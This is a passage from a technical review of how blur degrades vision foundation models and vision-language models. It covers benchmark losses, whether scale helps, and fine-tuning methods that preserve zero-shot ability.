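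The more familiar blurs did less harm. Motion blur lowered the InternVL models' accuracy by 0.7, 3.1 and 7.3 points at the three severities. For the largest Qwen model, Gaussian, defocus and motion blur were not among the five most harmful alterations at high severity, so each lowered its accuracy by at most 5.7 points. These settings are mild compared with the σ = 8 used in earlier experiments, so the results provide little evidence about strong blur.

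Glass blur was unusual because its mildest setting did the most damage, lowering accuracy by 8.1 points on MMBench and 5.5 on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues suggest that glass blur disturbs a transformer's image patches so that they no longer resemble the ones in its training data. The settings may also contribute, because they vary only the width of the Gaussian, and a wider Gaussian would smooth away more of the jagged edges that swapping pixels creates. If so, much of the harm comes from scrambled pixels, and training on ordinary blur might not remove it. For example, training on lens aberrations had done little to help DenseNet161 against glass blur.

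A small loss of accuracy does not always mean that a model sees well through blur, because it may be able to answer without the picture. Saxena and colleagues therefore also asked every question with no image. They divide the loss of accuracy by the benefit of having the picture at all:

(accuracy with the sharp image − accuracy with the altered image) / (accuracy with the sharp image − accuracy with no image).

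Including the image with each question raised accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Severe zoom blur removed 25% of that gain on MMBench and 78% on MMMU-Pro.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence that some answers do not depend on visual detail. The experimenters blurred images in seven steps, until the outlines of objects were no longer distinguishable. Many answers never changed, and a large share of those still counted as correct. This may help explain why, in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), defocus blur slightly raised the scores of LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an older vision-language model, on four of seven benchmarks and lowered them on the other three.

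Blur does more consistent harm when the task depends on fine detail. *THEMIS* (2026) tests whether models can find manipulated images in scientific papers. Blur did more damage than JPEG compression or rescaling, and it lowered GPT-5's score for locating copied regions by over 23%. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) covers the related task of marking the altered parts of a photograph. Gaussian blur also caused by far the steepest losses there, while noise did little harm.

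*Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tests a detector of AI-generated images built on the largest DINOv3 model. The detector stayed accurate under moderate blur. Under strong blur, it missed many more generated images but still rarely labeled a real photograph as generated. Someone could therefore use strong blur to hide a generated image from it.

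### Has scale removed the need for blur training?

As with the mCE, a better score on blurred images may only reflect higher accuracy on all images. To measure how much of it does, suppose model 1 scores a₁ on sharp images and loses d₁ points under blur, and model 2 scores a₂ and loses d₂. Model 2's lead on blurred images is

(a₂ − a₁) + (d₁ − d₂).

Under glass blur, DINOv2 is 23.9 points more accurate than CLIP (82.9% against 59.0%). It was already 18.2 points ahead on unaltered images (86.6% against 68.4%), so about three quarters of its lead has nothing to do with blur. Part of that gap comes from the test itself, because only DINOv2's classifier had been trained on ImageNet labels. The remaining 5.7 points of the lead arise because DINOv2 loses less accuracy under blur, 3.7 points against CLIP's 9.4.

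The vision-language models allow a better comparison of model sizes because each family includes models of similar design. The table uses MMBench and the mildest glass blur.

| Model | Sharp images | Mild glass blur | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 81.4% | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 82.0% | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 85.1% | 5.6 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 75.6% | 10.7 |
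| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1% | 79.8% | 9.3 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 77.1% | 9.5 |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5% | 81.1% | 7.4 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 82.1% | 6.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 74.6% | 10.7 |

Going from 4 to 8 billion weights raised Qwen's accuracy by 1.8 points on sharp images but by only 0.6 on blurred ones. The 30-billion model, which uses only 3 billion of its weights at a time, was much better on blurred images and only slightly better on sharp ones. The smallest Qwen and Molmo models lost less accuracy under blur than any InternVL model, so the family mattered more than the size. With 869 questions, differences of about a point could be due to chance.

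A model that makes fewer errors than another on sharp images can also lose that advantage on blurred ones. InternVL3.5-4B made 93% as many errors as Gemma-3-12B on sharp images, but 101% as many across all five types of blur and three severities. Qwen3-VL-30B kept its advantage, making 63% as many errors as Gemma on sharp images and 59% as many on blurred ones.

Averaged over all the alterations in the benchmark, each tenfold increase in model size reduced the drop in MMBench score by 0.4 points in the Qwen family, 1.0 in Molmo and 1.4 in InternVL. Each of these trends is based on only two or three models. In the Qwen family, the drop on MMMU-Pro instead grew by about 3 points per tenfold increase in size. This is probably because seeing the pictures raised the smallest Qwen model's score by only 7 points and the largest model's by 17, so the largest had more points to lose.

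Liu and colleagues found no general benefit of size either. The larger DINOv2 model's features changed less than the smaller one's under every alteration, but in the CLIP family, the larger models' features usually changed more. Architecture had a more consistent effect. CLIP's transformers were more stable than its convolutional networks of similar size under all nine alterations.

*Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* reports a similar pattern for microscope images of single cells. Transformers were the most accurate on both sharp and blurred images. The main advantage of large pretrained models over compact convolutional networks was higher accuracy on sharp images, and they were not clearly more resistant to blur.

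For everyday pictures with mild blur, a large pretrained model may be accurate enough without further training. Blur training is easier to justify when the blur is severe or the task depends on fine detail.

### Fine-tuning without losing other abilities

Fine-tuning a foundation model on blurred images could damage abilities that the fine-tuning data do not cover. Zero-shot classification is especially easy to damage, because it works only if an image's features stay close to those of the matching words.

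Liu and colleagues designed a fine-tuning method to prevent this. Let f be the original network, f′ the fine-tuned one and P(x) an altered copy of the image x. Training minimizes the average of

−cos(f′(x), f′(P(x))) − λ · cos(f(x), f′(x)),

where cos is the cosine similarity. The first term pulls the features of the altered copy towards those of the original image. The second keeps the new network's features for unaltered images close to the old ones. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 on 20,000 unlabelled ImageNet photographs, using JPEG compression as the alteration.

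| λ | Average radius | Zero-shot accuracy, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.084 | 68.4% |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 66.6% |
| 1 | 0.06 | 68.0% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 68.3% |

Without the second term, the features became very stable, but zero-shot classification accuracy was close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. A consistency loss can cause the same problem when it outweighs the ordinary loss. With λ = 1, the radius fell by roughly a quarter and accuracy by only 0.4 points. The same method could use blur instead of compression, but accuracy might drop more, since defocus moves CLIP's features further than compression does.

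Another option is to leave the pretrained network unchanged. *DINO-Detect* (2025) describes a detector of AI-generated images that feeds DINOv3's features into small networks. The researchers train only these small networks, using pairs of sharp and motion-blurred copies. They train the networks to give correct answers, produce similar features for the two copies, and give the same answer on the blurred copy as on the sharp one. DINOv3 keeps its abilities on other tasks because its weights do not change, but the small networks can use only the information that its features retain from a blurred image.

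Training can also make a vision-language model more robust to several corruptions at once. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adds a denoising task meant to improve the model's internal representation of images. In tests on two models, it raised scores under severe blur, noise, weather effects and digital artefacts on all 11 benchmarks. On unaltered images, the score on one benchmark, MME, fell slightly.

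Fine-tuning a model for another purpose may weaken its robustness to blur. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 84 CLIP models, which found that fine-tuning could reduce their shape bias and that sensitivity to blur depended strongly on the design of the image network.

None of these experiments fine-tuned a foundation model's own weights on blur and then measured all three of the following: accuracy on blurred images, accuracy on sharp images and zero-shot ability. Gao and colleagues came closest by briefly fine-tuning a vision transformer, but they tested it only on ImageNet's fixed list of classes. InternVL2.5-26B was tested only on reading measuring devices after it was fine-tuned with motion blur. Anyone who fine-tunes such a model on blur should therefore test it before and after on sharp images from tasks outside the fine-tuning data.
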